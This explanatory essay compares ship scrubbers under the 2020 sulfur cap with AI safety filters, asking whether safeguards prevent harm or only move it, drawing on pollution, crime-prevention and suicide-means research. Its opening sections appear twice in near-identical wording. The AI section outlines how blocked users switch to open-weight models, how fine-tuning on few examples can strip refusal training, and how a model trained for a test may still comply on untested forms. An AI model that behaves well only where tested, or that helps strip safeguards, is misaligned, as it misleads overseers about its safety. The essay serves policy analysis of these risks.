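# Marine scrubbers and AI safety filters: when compliance moves harm instead of reducing it

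## How a safety rule can move harm instead of reducing it

Since 2020, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, has required ships to emit less sulfur into the air. Thousands of ships complied by fitting scrubbers, which use seawater to wash sulfur oxides out of the exhaust, and discharging the dirty water into the sea. More than 45 countries have since restricted that discharge. States also have a general duty under the law of the sea not to turn one type of pollution into another.

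Safety filters on artificial intelligence (AI), which block harmful requests or answers, raise a similar problem. When a filter blocks a request, the user may give up, or may take it to another website or to a model that has no filter. Something similar can happen within a single model if its developer trains it to behave well on a particular test but it still misbehaves in situations the test doesn't cover. How much harm do these safeguards prevent, and how much do they only move?

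### What counts as displacement

Displacement is harm that rises in one place because a rule or safeguard reduced it in another. An increase that happens for reasons unrelated to the rule is not displacement.

Harm can move to another medium, as when sulfur leaves a ship's exhaust and ends up in seawater, or to another place, as when a company shifts its dirtiest work to a site with looser rules. People can also change their tools, or wait until a patrol has gone home. Criminologists, who have spent decades checking whether crime moves when police block it, have a slightly different list. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Defining Displacement*, a guide for police departments, names changes of time, place, target, tactic and type of offence. It counts a new offender stepping in for an arrested one as replacement rather than displacement, which keeps the focus on what blocked people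 do next.

When harm falls where a rule applies, four different things may be going on elsewhere, and people often mix them up:

- Harm elsewhere rises. If the rule caused the rise, this is displacement.
- Harm elsewhere stays the same. The fall is then real prevention, however bad things are elsewhere. A fraudster who never used a filtered AI model was out of the filter's reach from the start, and the fraud is harm that the filter did not touch. It is not harm that the filter moved.
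- Harm elsewhere also falls. Criminologists call this diffusion of benefits. Burglars may avoid the streets next to a patrolled area, for example, because they don't know where the patrols stop.
- Harm becomes harder to see. Offenders may switch to crimes that victims rarely report, or AI users to a model that nobody monitors. This can happen alongside any of the other three, and it makes them hard to tell apart.

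### The displacement ratio

The displacement ratio is the harm added elsewhere divided by the harm removed where the rule applies. A ratio of 0 means that no harm moved. A ratio below 1 means that the rule still reduces harm overall, and a ratio above 1 means that it increases it. The ratio is negative if the rule also reduces harm elsewhere. In the policing guide's example, a project prevents 100 crimes in its target area but 50 extra crimes occur nearby, so the ratio is 0.5 and the net reduction is 50 crimes.

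Here is an example closer to AI, with invented numbers. Suppose a filter blocks 100 users, each of whom would otherwise have caused one unit of harm. Forty give up. The other 60 switch to a model without a filter, but that model is less capable, so they succeed only half as often and cause 30 units of harm. The ratio is 30 divided by 100, or 0.3. So 30% of the harm moved and the filter prevented 70%. The same sum as a product:

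ratio = share who switch × relative success × relative harm per success = 0.6 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.3

Only the last term can push the ratio above 1. Suppose each success on the alternative model does four times as much damage, perhaps because nobody can close the user's account after the first offence. Then the ratio is 0.6 × 0.5 × 4 = 1.2, and 120 units of harm have replaced 100. At these switching and success rates, total harm rises if each success on the alternative does more than about 3.3 times as much damage. Criminologists call displacement "malign" when it makes matters worse, for instance because the new offences are more serious or fall on more vulnerable victims, and "benign" when the new harm is smaller than the old.

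The number of users who switch is therefore not very informative on its own. In the first example, most of the blocked users switched, and the filter still prevented most of the harm. If only one blocked user in ten switched, but to something ten times as damaging and just as likely to work, the rule would not reduce harm at all. Users who get past the filter on the original model are a separate case, because they have not switched. Because of them, the filter removed less harm than it seemed to, which makes the denominator of the fraction smaller.

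The ratio also needs a common unit of harm, and real cases seldom supply one.

### Factories that moved pollution from air to water

The closest land-based parallel to the ship scrubber comes from the United States. Under the Clean Air Act, if even one air monitor in a county records pollution above the federal limit, the state has to bring the county back within it, through measures such as tighter permits for industrial plants. Water rules are separate and have gaps, so a plant owner can obey the air rule by catching pollutants in liquid and disposing of the liquid. After lawsuits over air quality, one power plant fitted scrubbers to its smokestacks and dumped the liquid waste into the Allegheny River.

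Gibson (2019), in *Regulation-Induced Pollution Substitution*, tested whether such cases are typical. He used the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal register in which large plants report their yearly releases of several hundred chemicals, to compare plants that came under the air rules with plants that did not, before and after the rules took effect. Regulated plants increased their releases into water by 105%. In an earlier working paper with the same title, Gibson (2016) estimated that regulated plants cut their particulate emissions to air by 38%.

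Those two percentages have very different bases, so comparing them directly exaggerates how much pollution moved to water. Plants in the register release roughly six times as much particulate matter into the air as into water. If a plant used to release 600 pounds into the air and 100 into water, a 38% cut removes 228 pounds from the air and a 105% increase adds 105 pounds to the water, or about 0.46 pounds added for each pound removed. This is a rough estimate based on averages, and it counts only pounds. A pound of metal dust may do more or less damage in a river than in the air over a town. When Gibson weighted the releases by toxicity, the estimated increase in water pollution was larger but much less precise.

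Pollution also moved to other places. When one plant came under the rules, the same company's unregulated plants increased their air pollution by 13% in the working paper and 11% in the published version. These increases added up because companies had many unregulated plants. In the working paper's example, an average company has 1.4 regulated plants and 21 unregulated ones in the same broad industry. The regulated plants cut air pollution by 4,772 pounds, while the others added 2,740 pounds, offsetting 57% of the cut. With the published 11% and everything else unchanged, the offset would be about 49%. Any pollution moved into water is additional. The offset may be larger for a different pollutant. *Intrafirm Leakage*, a working paper on companies only partly covered by the same Act's ozone rules, reports that increases elsewhere in the company cancelled the cuts completely.

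Greenstone (2003), in *Estimating Regulation-Induced Substitution*, had reached a much more encouraging result. In the American iron and steel industry from 1987 to 1997, releases into water and land fell under the air rules by about as much as releases into the air. This shows little sign of displacement and, if anything, suggests the opposite.

Much of the disagreement between the two seems to come from which plants they count as regulated. Greenstone treated every plant in a county that exceeded the limit as regulated. Gibson found that emissions fell only at plants within about a kilometre of the monitor that recorded the violation, which suggests that officials put pressure on the plants nearest the problem and leave the rest alone. Averaging over the county mixes a few plants that changed a lot with many that did not change at all. When Gibson reran the analysis on whole counties, the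 effect on water disappeared there too.

I would not treat the 105% as settled, though.

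## How a safety rule can move harm instead of reducing it

Since 2020, a rule of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, has required ships to cut the sulfur they emit to the air. Thousands of ships complied by using devices called scrubbers to wash sulfur oxides out of their exhaust with seawater, then discharging the dirty water into the sea. More than 45 countries have since restricted that discharge. Under the law of the sea, states also have a general duty not to transform one type of pollution into another.

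Artificial intelligence (AI) safety filters, which block harmful requests or answers, raise a similar problem. Someone whose request is blocked may give up, or may take it to another website or to a model with no filter. Harm can also move within a single model, if its developer trains it to behave well on a particular test but it still misbehaves in situations the test leaves out. How much harm do these safeguards prevent, and how much do they only move?

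### What counts as displacement

Displacement occurs when harm increases in one place because a rule or safeguard reduced it in another. Increases unrelated to the rule or safeguard don't count as displacement.

Harm can move to another medium, as when a scrubber moves sulfur from a ship's exhaust into seawater. It can move to another place, as when a company shifts its dirtiest work to a site with looser rules. People can also change their tools or wait until a patrol leaves. Criminologists, who have studied for decades whether crime moves when police block it, use a slightly different list. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Defining Displacement*, a guide for police departments, lists changes of time, place, target, tactic and type of offence. It treats a new offender taking the place of an arrested one as replacement, so displacement covers only what blocked people do next.

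When harm falls where a rule applies, four different things may be going on elsewhere, and people often mix them up:

- Harm elsewhere rises. If the rule caused the rise, this is displacement.
- Harm elsewhere stays the same. The fall is then real prevention, however bad things are elsewhere. A fraudster who never used a filtered AI model was out of the filter's reach from the start, so the filter neither prevented that fraud nor moved it.
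- Harm elsewhere also falls. Criminologists call this diffusion of benefits. Burglars may avoid the streets next to a patrolled area, for example, because they don't know where the patrols stop.
- Harm becomes harder to see. Offenders may switch to crimes that victims rarely report, or AI users to a model that nobody monitors. This can happen alongside any of the other three, and it makes them hard to tell apart.

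### The displacement ratio

The displacement ratio is the harm added elsewhere divided by the harm removed where the rule applies. A ratio of 0 means no harm moved. The rule reduces total harm if the ratio is below 1 and increases it if the ratio is above 1. If the benefits spread and harm falls elsewhere too, the ratio is negative. In the policing guide's example, a project prevents 100 crimes in its target area but 50 extra crimes occur elsewhere, so the net reduction is 50 crimes and the ratio is 0.5.

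Here is an example closer to AI, with invented numbers. Suppose a filter blocks 100 users, each of whom would otherwise have caused one unit of harm. Forty give up. The other 60 switch to a model without a filter, but that model is less capable, so they succeed only half as often and cause 30 units of harm. The ratio is 30 divided by 100, or 0.3. So 30% of the harm moved and the filter prevented 70%. The same sum as a product:

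ratio = share who switch × relative success × relative harm per success = 0.6 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.3

The last term can push the ratio above 1. Suppose each success on the alternative model does four times as much damage, perhaps because nobody can close the user's account after the first offence. Then the ratio is 0.6 × 0.5 × 4 = 1.2, and 120 units of harm have replaced 100. At these switching and success rates, total harm stays the same if each success on the alternative does about 3.3 times as much damage. Criminologists call displacement "malign" when it makes matters worse, for instance because the new offences are more serious or the victims more vulnerable, and "benign" when the new harm is smaller than the old.

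The number of users who switch is therefore a poor measure, by itself, of how much harm a rule prevents. In the first example, most of the blocked users switched, and the filter still prevented most of the harm. If only one user in ten switched, but to something ten times as damaging and just as likely to work, the rule would achieve nothing. Users who get past the filter on the original model are a separate matter because they have not switched. They mean that the filter removed less harm than it seemed to, which makes the denominator of the fraction smaller.

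The ratio also needs a common unit of harm, and real cases seldom supply one.

### Factories that moved pollution from air to water

The closest land-based parallel to the ship scrubber comes from the United States. Under the Clean Air Act, if even one air monitor in a county exceeds the federal limit, the state must bring the county back within the limit, partly by tightening industrial plants' permits. Rules on water are separate, so a plant owner can obey the air rule by catching pollutants in liquid and then disposing of the liquid. Gibson (2016), in the working paper *Regulation-induced pollution substitution*, describes a power plant that fitted scrubbers to its smokestacks after lawsuits over air quality and dumped the liquid waste into the Allegheny River.

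Gibson examined whether such cases are typical, using the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal register in which large plants report their yearly releases of several hundred chemicals. Gibson compared plants that came under the air rules with plants that did not, before and after the rules took effect. In the published study, Gibson (2019) reports that regulated plants increased their releases into water by 105%. The working paper reports that their particulate emissions to air fell by 38%.

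Those two percentages can't be compared directly because they have very different bases. Plants in the register release roughly six times as much particulate matter into the air as into water. If a plant released 600 pounds into the air and 100 into water, a 38% cut would remove 228 pounds from the air and a 105% increase would add 105 pounds to the water, or about 0.46 pounds for each pound removed from the air. This is a rough estimate from averages, and it compares weight, not harm. A pound of metal dust in a river may do more or less damage than a pound in the air over a town. When Gibson weighted the releases by toxicity, the estimated increase in water pollution was larger but much less precise.

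Pollution also moved to other places. When one plant came under the rules, the same company's unregulated plants increased their air pollution by 13% according to the working paper and 11% according to the published version. These increases added up because companies had many such plants. In the working paper's example, an average company has 1.4 regulated plants and 21 unregulated ones in the same broad industry. The regulated plants cut 4,772 pounds and the others added 2,740, or 0.57 pounds for each pound cut. With the published 11% and everything else unchanged, that would be about 0.49 pounds. Neither figure includes whatever went into the water. The offset may be larger for a different pollutant. *Intrafirm Leakage*, a working paper on companies only partly covered by the ozone rules of the same Act, reports that increases elsewhere in the company fully offset the cuts.

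Greenstone (2003), in *Estimating Regulation-Induced Substitution*, had reached a much more encouraging result. He followed the American iron and steel industry from 1987 to 1997 and found that, under the air rules, releases into all other media fell by about as much as releases into the air. This shows little sign of displacement and, if anything, suggests the opposite.

Much of the disagreement between Greenstone and Gibson seems to come from which plants they count as regulated. Greenstone counted every plant in an offending county. Gibson found that emissions fell only at plants within about a kilometre of a monitor that had recorded pollution above the limit, which suggests that officials put pressure on the plants nearest the problem and leave the rest alone. Averaging over the county mixes a few plants that changed a lot with many that did not change at all. When Gibson reran the analysis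 on whole counties, the effect on water disappeared there too.

The 105% estimate is far from certain, though. The standard error in the working paper implies a range from about 6% to nearly 300%, and the estimate loses statistical significance if the one-kilometre cut-off is moved 50 metres outward or 100 metres inward. In primary metals, the group that includes steel, releases into water rose by 219% while air emissions barely fell, which is odd if water releases are supposed to be replacing air emissions. The finding about other plants in the same company is more robust and holds at every cut-off Gibson tried.

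These companies could easily switch because some air-cleaning equipment produces liquid waste as a by-product, and they already owned the other plants. Releases to water were also often unregulated. The register covers 689 chemicals, while the priority list under the Clean Water Act has 126.

### Crime prevention

Offenders turn out to be less adaptable than factory owners. In 2009 the criminologists Guerette and Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, meaning measures such as better locks or lighting that make a crime harder in a particular setting. The evaluations contained 574 separate checks for displacement or diffusion. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, two independent reviewers recorded for each check whether the evidence was "consistent with" either one. They saw signs of displacement in 26% of the checks and of diffusion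 in 27%. Another page of the same guide, *The Evidence on Displacement*, breaks down 572 of the checks by form:

| What changed | Checks | Displacement | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Type of offence | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Tactic | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |

The usual summary of this research is that displacement is the exception and diffusion at least as common. For place that is right. For the other four forms taken together, displacement appeared in 28% of checks and diffusion in only 17%. An AI user who switches models changes tools and stays at the same desk, so the thinly studied rows are probably the closer comparison. (Tactic, the nearest of them, does have the lowest rate of displacement, but on 49 checks.)

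These figures measure how often crime moved, but not how much of it moved. Only 13 of the studies allowed the amounts to be compared, and only for crime that moved to another place. In those studies, the displaced crime tended to be smaller than the reduction in crime, so the ratio of the two tended to be below 1.

Later reviews broadly agree about displacement to nearby places. Abt, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Crime, place, policy, and politics*, examined 17 systematic reviews of area-based efforts against crime and concluded that these efforts do not substantially push crime into nearby areas. CREST's *The unintended consequences of crime prevention measures*, a summary from a British centre for research on security threats, gives a higher figure for displacement. Of 69 studies that looked for it, 38 (55%) found some. The counting method probably explains part of the gap between 55%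 and 26%, because a study with five checks and one positive result counts as a study that found displacement. In one CREST case, burglaries of homes fell after a scheme for marking household property, while burglaries of businesses rose. But of the 33 studies that looked for diffusion, 30 found it.

According to the policing guide, how easily crime moves depends on how motivated offenders are, what they already know how to do, and whether another opportunity is close by. If the local supermarket improves its security, a casual shoplifter will not travel to a distant one, but a career criminal or someone paying for an addiction is more likely to. After street closures and intensive policing at a street prostitution market in London, researchers found that many of the women had been in the trade only because it was an easy way to make money, and that many gave it up. Even determined offenders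 need time to scout new territory or learn a new method, and crime falls at least during that time.

All of these counts could be too low, because an offender who moves to another jurisdiction or takes up internet fraud may drop out of the data, and an evaluator would record that as a success.

### Coal gas and suicide in Britain

British homes once used gas made from coal, which contained enough carbon monoxide to kill. From 1958, suppliers gradually replaced it with non-poisonous gas. *A Brief Analysis of Suicide Methods and Trends in Virginia* gives the carbon monoxide content of British domestic gas as 13% in 1955 and zero in 1975. The change removed a very common method of suicide for everyone and left all the others available, so it is a fairly clean test of whether people switch methods when one is removed.

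*Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates*, a systematic review, reports that suicides by domestic gas in England and Wales fell from 10.4 per 100,000 people in 1962–63 to 1.75 in 1970–71. Suicides by all methods fell from 24.15 to 16.15. Gas suicides therefore fell by 8.65 and the total by 8.00, so suicides by other methods rose by 0.65. If all of that rise came from people switching methods, the displacement ratio was about 0.08.

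In Scotland, by contrast, gas suicides fell by 4.00 per 100,000 between 1962 and 1975, from 4.21 to 0.21, but total suicides fell by only 0.94. The same calculation gives a ratio of about 0.77. Some of the difference may come from the longer period, which gave other factors time to raise the suicide rate. Such factors can have a large effect. In Northern Ireland, during years of civil disorder, gas suicides fell from 2.06 per 100,000 to zero between 1964 and 1988, while total suicides rose from 5.42 to 9.69, far more than switching could account for.

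The figure for England and Wales is also uncertain. A separate estimate in the same review suggests that deaths by other methods rose by 28% there, which would put the ratio nearer 0.45 when applied to the 1962–63 rates. Some accounts of the episode omit the rise. *An Urgent Need to Restrict Access to Pesticides Based on Human Lethality*, for example, describes a 30% national decline with no compensating increase in other methods. The review's table does not support this, although both estimates for England and Wales leave the ratio well below 1.

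Some groups switched methods more than others. *Suicide in Sri Lanka 1975–2012*, which compares this case with Sri Lanka's pesticide bans, reports that deaths from drug overdose rose, mostly among women and younger men. *Controlling Access to Suicide Means* helps explain why so many people did not switch at all. It stresses that a suicidal crisis is usually short and that people tend to prefer one particular method, so if that method is out of reach, the crisis may pass before they turn to another. Those who do switch often choose a less lethal method, and more of them survive. Both parts of the ratio, the share of people who switch and the relative lethality of the methods they switch to, are therefore low.

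A study can end too early to detect displaced harm. *Suicide epidemics* traces a rise in suicides by car exhaust in England and Wales between 1975 and 1992, after the gas supply had become safe. It is very hard to say whether any of those deaths were displaced, because most of the people involved would have been different from those at risk before the gas supply changed. A study that ended in 1971 could not have counted them in any case.

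### Safety filters, hosted models and open-weight models

AI developers can put safeguards in at several points, and they usually combine them. During training, they can use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model towards the answers they rate highly. Developers also write attacks and train the model to refuse them. Around the finished model they can place classifiers, separate programs that read a request or an answer and block it if it looks dangerous. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, describe this layering as defence in depth, meaning that if one safeguard fails, another may still work. But skilled attackers with ten attempts still got past the safeguards about half the time.

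A developer's control over how a model is used depends on where the model runs. A hosted model runs on its developer's servers, so the developer can filter, record or refuse any request and close the account of a user who keeps making refused requests. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, the numbers that determine its answers, and run the model privately. The user's requests then never reach a classifier on the developer's servers, and the developer has no account to close.

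A downloaded model keeps its refusal training, but the user can remove it by training the model further, which is called fine-tuning. Researchers have tried to make open-weight models resist such changes, for instance by making them "unlearn" dangerous material. Bengio and colleagues report that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse the unlearning.

A user blocked by a hosted model can therefore switch to an open-weight one. In November 2025, Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed models, and that the gap was shrinking. The relative success of someone who switches may be close to 1 for a task that last year's models could already do, but close to 0 for a task that only the newest hosted models can do, until the open models catch up. A filter on the newest model might then do more to delay harm by some months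 than to prevent it, although a delay can be very useful if people use it to prepare.

The other terms are harder to guess. Running a model privately takes some skill and suitable hardware, and the crime studies suggest that a modest obstacle can stop casual offenders. It is unlikely to stop committed ones. They may be few, but they could account for most of the harm where a single success would be catastrophic. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons.

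Training aimed at a particular test fits the scheme less neatly, because no user has to move. A model may learn to refuse the kinds of request in the test but still comply when the same request takes another form. If it already complied with that other form before the training, the training left that harm unchanged. The training displaced harm only if it made the model behave worse in situations the test doesn't cover, and checking this requires measuring the model's behaviour in those situations before and after training.

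Removing dangerous material from the data before training is one kind of safeguard that does stay with the files when they are copied. The model never learns the material, so later fine-tuning has less to bring back. Bengio and colleagues summarise the evidence so far as showing that this works better against complex abilities, such as helping with weapons, than against simple ones, such as writing offensive text. Developers also struggle to be sure they have caught everything in such large datasets.

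## The 2020 sulfur cap and why ships installed scrubbers

Most large ships used to burn heavy fuel oil, the thick residue left when a refinery distils crude oil into more valuable fuels. Heavy fuel oil is cheap and high in sulfur, which leaves the engine as sulfur oxides, mainly sulfur dioxide. These gases cause heart and lung disease and acid rain.

Regulation 14 in Annex VI of MARPOL, the IMO's convention on pollution from ships, limits the sulfur in ships' fuel. On 1 January 2020 the limit fell from 3.50% of the fuel's weight to 0.50%. A stricter limit of 0.10% has applied since 2015 in four emission control areas: the Baltic, the North Sea, the coastal waters of the United States and Canada, and the US Caribbean. The stricter limit took effect in the Mediterranean in May 2025 and, according to the IMO, will take effect in the Norwegian Sea and the Canadian Arctic in March 2027.

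Governments agreed on the 0.50% limit in 2008. Osipova, Georgeff and Comer (2021), in *Global scrubber washwater discharges under IMO's 2020 fuel sulfur limit*, explain that the agreement allowed a delay until 2025 if low-sulfur fuel was scarce, and that the IMO kept to 2020 after research showed there would be enough. Since March 2020, a "carriage ban" has also prohibited ships without scrubbers from carrying high-sulfur fuel for their own use, so an inspector only has to find the fuel and doesn't have to catch the ship burning it.

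### The equivalence test

Regulation 4 of the same annex lets a ship's flag state, the country that registers it, approve an "equivalent" to low-sulfur fuel, meaning any equipment or method that controls emissions at least as well. The original plan was to allow scrubbers only in the special control areas, but the 2008 revision opened the option to ships everywhere (Comer, Georgeff and Osipova, 2020, *Air emissions and water pollution discharges from ships with scrubbers*).

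The IMO's guidelines base equivalence on the ratio of sulfur dioxide to carbon dioxide in the exhaust. They use a ratio because the concentration of sulfur dioxide alone varies with the amount of air mixed into the exhaust. The air dilutes both gases equally, so the ratio stays the same. Marine fuels all contain roughly the same share of carbon, so the amount of carbon dioxide indicates how much fuel was burned.

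The IMO's 2009 guidelines list the ratio of sulfur dioxide (in parts per million) to carbon dioxide (in percent) in the exhaust from each grade of fuel. The ratio is 151.7 for fuel with 3.50% sulfur, 21.7 for 0.50% and 4.3 for 0.10%. It follows from the fuel's composition. Oil with 0.50% sulfur and about 87% carbon contains one sulfur atom for about every 460 carbon atoms, so its exhaust contains one molecule of sulfur dioxide for about every 460 of carbon dioxide, which is a ratio of 21.7. A ship that burns 3.50% fuel therefore has to remove about 86% of its sulfur dioxide to match 0.50% fuel on the open ocean (1 − 21.7/151.7), and about 97% to match 0.10% fuel in a control area.

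The test covers only emissions to air. Regulation 4 does direct flag states to "endeavour not to impair or damage" the environment when they approve an equivalent, and the guidelines separately limit the acidity of washwater and some of its contents. But Comer and colleagues point out that flag states apply those guidelines voluntarily. More importantly, the test doesn't compare a scrubber's discharges into the sea with those of a ship on low-sulfur fuel, which produces no washwater.

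Even for air pollution, the test covers only one pollutant. Comer and colleagues estimated that a ship burning heavy fuel oil with a scrubber emits more carbon dioxide, particulate matter and black carbon than one burning marine gas oil, a light distilled fuel. This is a demanding comparison for scrubbers, because marine gas oil is among the cleaner fuels ships use and most ships switched to cheaper blends with 0.50% sulfur.

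### How a scrubber works

An open-loop scrubber, the most common type, pumps in seawater and sprays it through the exhaust in the funnel. Sulfur dioxide dissolves in the droplets and makes them acidic. Oxygen then turns the dissolved sulfur dioxide into sulfate, a reaction that releases more acid. Bicarbonate in the seawater neutralises acid and gives off some carbon dioxide. The used water runs back into the sea, carrying the sulfate along with metals and other contaminants from the exhaust.

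This takes a lot of water. *Modelling global scrubber washwater discharges under IMO's 2020 fuel sulfur limit* (2021), a presentation by the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, assumes 45 tonnes per megawatt-hour of energy. At that rate, a ship running at 20 megawatts would discharge 900 tonnes an hour.

Even so, there is too little seawater in the scrubber to neutralise all the acid. Forty-five tonnes of typical seawater can neutralise about 100 moles of acid (a mole is the chemist's unit for counting molecules). Producing a megawatt-hour takes about 200 kilograms of fuel, which yields over 400 moles of acid if it is 3.50% sulfur. On this rough calculation, the water neutralises about a quarter of the acid on board, and the surrounding sea has to neutralise the rest.

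A closed-loop scrubber sprays an alkaline solution instead and reuses it. The crew treats the water, stores the sludge for disposal on land, and discharges a small stream called bleed-off. In the ICCT presentation, the assumed discharge is 0.1 tonnes per megawatt-hour, 450 times less than for an open-loop system, but the bleed-off is much more concentrated. Some closed-loop scrubbers can hold all their water on board for short periods. Hybrid scrubbers can switch between the two modes, and crews mostly use the closed one in port or near the coast. An open-loop scrubber needs no alkali and leaves no sludge to store, which is presumably part of its appeal. Its water flow is often too large to treat on board.

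Suppose a ship burns 100 tonnes of fuel a day with 3.50% sulfur, or 3.5 tonnes of sulfur. If an open-loop scrubber only just meets the global limit, 0.5 tonnes leave through the funnel and 3 tonnes go into the sea. A ship burning 0.50% sulfur fuel also emits 0.5 tonnes to the air, but puts none into the sea through washwater. The scrubber's displacement ratio is therefore 1 by weight of sulfur. Weight is a poor guide to harm because sulfate is already one of the main salts in seawater, and the acid and other contaminants matter more.

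### What a scrubber costs and what it saves

Owners bought scrubbers because high-sulfur fuel is cheaper. Shortly before the cap took effect, The Loadstar, a logistics news site, put the cost of a scrubber at $5–10 million. According to Osipova and colleagues, a large cargo ship can burn more than 100 tonnes of fuel a day. A ship that burns 100 tonnes a day for an assumed 250 days a year uses 25,000 tonnes annually.

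The other number needed is the price gap. Ship & Bunker's *Global Average Bunker Price*, an index of marine fuel prices, shows high-sulfur fuel selling for an average of $170 a tonne less than 0.50% fuel in the fourth quarter of 2026, up to 26 October. So:

yearly saving = 25,000 tonnes × $170 = $4.25 million

payback time = $5–10 million ÷ $4.25 million = about 1.2 to 2.4 years

The answer depends heavily on the price gap, which has changed a lot. The table repeats the calculation for the same ship at other times. The 2020 prices are for Rotterdam and come from *Measurement of Sulfur-Dioxide Emissions from Ocean-Going Vessels in Belgium Using Novel Techniques* (Van Roy, Van Nieuwenhove and colleagues, 2022). The later prices are global averages.

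| When | Price gap per tonne | Yearly saving | Payback time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 January 2020 | $294 | $7.4 million | 0.7–1.4 years |
| 28 April 2020 | $27 | $0.7 million | 7–15 years |
| 2025 average | about $100 | $2.5 million | 2–4 years |
| October 2026 | $170 | $4.25 million | 1.2–2.4 years |

In spring 2020, the pandemic cut fuel prices and the price gap between high- and low-sulfur fuel nearly vanished, so scrubbers saved their owners little money. Even so, over 95% of ships with open-loop scrubbers broke even within five years.

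The sum leaves out maintenance, time in the shipyard and power for the pumps, which Van Roy and colleagues say can take up to 10% of a ship's electricity capacity. It also leaves out a large saving for ships that spend much of their time in control areas, where the alternative is 0.10% fuel. In Rotterdam on 3 May 2022, high-sulfur fuel was $175 a tonne cheaper than 0.50% fuel and $623 a tonne cheaper than 0.10% fuel.

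Savings depend just as much on the ship's size. A ship that burns 20 tonnes a day would save only $850,000 a year at the October 2026 price gap. Its scrubber would presumably cost less than a large ship's, but at $5 million it would take about six years to pay back. These figures exclude the damage from washwater because the owner doesn't pay for it.

### How many ships have scrubbers

According to *Poison in the water* (2025), a report by the campaign group Pacific Environment, people originally expected that few ships would use scrubbers and that owners would soon phase them out as low-sulfur fuel became available. The early numbers fitted that expectation. In August 2014, the data company IHS Markit counted just 140 ships that had a scrubber or had one on order.

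The increase came just before the global cap. Comer and colleagues give yearly counts up to 2020 from DNV GL, a company that certifies ships. The later counts come from Clarksons, a shipping broker and data provider, as reported by Pacific Environment and the trade publisher Riviera.

| Date | Ships with scrubbers |
|---|---|
| 2008 | 3 |
| 2015 | 243 |
| 2018 | 732 |
| 2019 | 3,156 |
| 2020 (including ships due by the end of the year) | 4,341 |
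| Start of 2025 | more than 7,400 |
| 1 January 2026 | 6,912 |

The apparent fall during 2025 is probably not real. Clarksons calls its 2026 figure conservative and leaves out ships still waiting for a retrofit, so the two counts may not cover the same ships. Pacific Environment's report also misdates the 243 figure to 2020 instead of 2015, so its numbers should be used with some caution. The 2026 figure may well be too low, since Van Roy, Merveille and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of the Effect of International Maritime Regulations on Air Quality*, had already gathered the names of 7,564 scrubber ships from two official databases.

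Fuel sales are a better guide than ship counts to how much sulfur passes through scrubbers, because ship counts understate the fuel involved. The 6,912 ships are about 5% of the world fleet by number, judging from the other shares in the Clarksons data, but 31% by tonnage. This fits the payback calculation, since the biggest fuel users gain most. At Singapore, high-sulfur fuel made up 41.9% of marine fuel sales in the first nine months of 2026, up from 38.6% a year earlier, according to Ship & Bunker's *Insights & Analysis*. Because of the carriage ban, only ships with scrubbers may normally burn that fuel. Singapore may not be typical of other ports.

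Global Maritime Hub's *Scrubber uptake in container shipping slows as fuel price delta shrinks* reports that a record 42% of the container fleet had scrubbers in January 2026, but that growth had dropped sharply. It attributes the slowdown to stricter environmental rules, new ships built for other fuels, and a fuel price gap in Rotterdam that shrank from $100 a tonne in 2023 to $56 in 2025. The global gap has widened again since then, and averaged $200 a tonne in the third quarter of 2026. If that lasts, scrubber orders could pick up.

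### What the cap did for the air

The best-known figures for the cap's benefits are forecasts. The IMO expected sulfur oxide emissions from ships to fall by 77%, or 8.5 million tonnes. A study that Finland submitted to the IMO in 2016 estimated that keeping the old limit from 2020 to 2025 would cause more than 570,000 additional premature deaths worldwide, or over 100,000 a year. Osipova and colleagues cite a lower estimate of tens of thousands of deaths prevented each year. Even that is a very large benefit to weigh against any harm that washwater does in the sea.

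Since 2015, Belgian researchers have measured emissions from ships in the southern North Sea using a coastguard aircraft that flies through the ships' exhaust plumes. The aircraft carries a "sniffer", a set of sensors that measures sulfur dioxide and carbon dioxide. The researchers use the ratio of the two gases to calculate how much sulfur the fuel contained. For a ship with a scrubber, the result is the sulfur content of fuel that would have produced the same emissions without one.

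Van Roy and colleagues report that the average fell 18%, from 0.083% before 2020 to 0.068% afterwards. The share of ships over the limit fell from 6.1% in 2018–19 to 3.1% in 2020–22.

The size of this drop is weak evidence of the cap's effect on the open ocean, because the North Sea was already a control area with a limit of 0.10%. The new rules did make it harder to cheat there. Before 2020, a ship could arrive with heavy fuel oil that was legal further out and keep burning it. After the carriage ban, a ship without a scrubber could not legally have fuel above 0.50% sulfur on board.

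Fuel prices also collapsed in 2020, which left little to gain from cheating, and air patrols had been pushing violations down for years. There is good evidence for the price explanation. In the 2022 paper, differences in the price gap between fuels accounted for about 80% of the variation in violation rates. When the gap reached record levels after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the share of ships over the limit rose from 2.0% in 2021 to 4.9% in 2022.

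Earlier rules had already cut much of the sulfur pollution from ships off the Belgian coast. Shipping's share of Belgium's sulfur dioxide pollution fell from over 10% in the early 2000s to 3% in 2015. The researchers project that it will rise to about 7% by 2030.

### Scrubber ships broke the air limit more often

The Belgian data also show that ships with scrubbers emitted, on average, about a third more sulfur dioxide for the same amount of fuel than ships without them, although regulation 4 assumes that a scrubber keeps exhaust as clean as low-sulfur fuel would. From July 2015 to November 2022, the aircraft measured sulfur emissions from 6,954 ships. Of the ships with scrubbers, 9.5% were over the limit, compared with 6.9% of those without. Average emissions were equivalent to burning fuel with 0.100% sulfur for ships with scrubbers and 0.075% for the others.

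Those rates cover the whole period, which probably makes the gap look smaller than it was. Violations were far more common in 2015, when about 17% of all ships were over the limit, than after 2020. Scrubbers were rare in those early years, so ships without them committed most of the violations. Judging from the overall rates, only about one in nine of the measured ships, or some 800, had a scrubber. A few ships account for several violations each, including a British-flagged ship that was over the limit nine times in 2016–17 while its crew was still getting a new scrubber to work.

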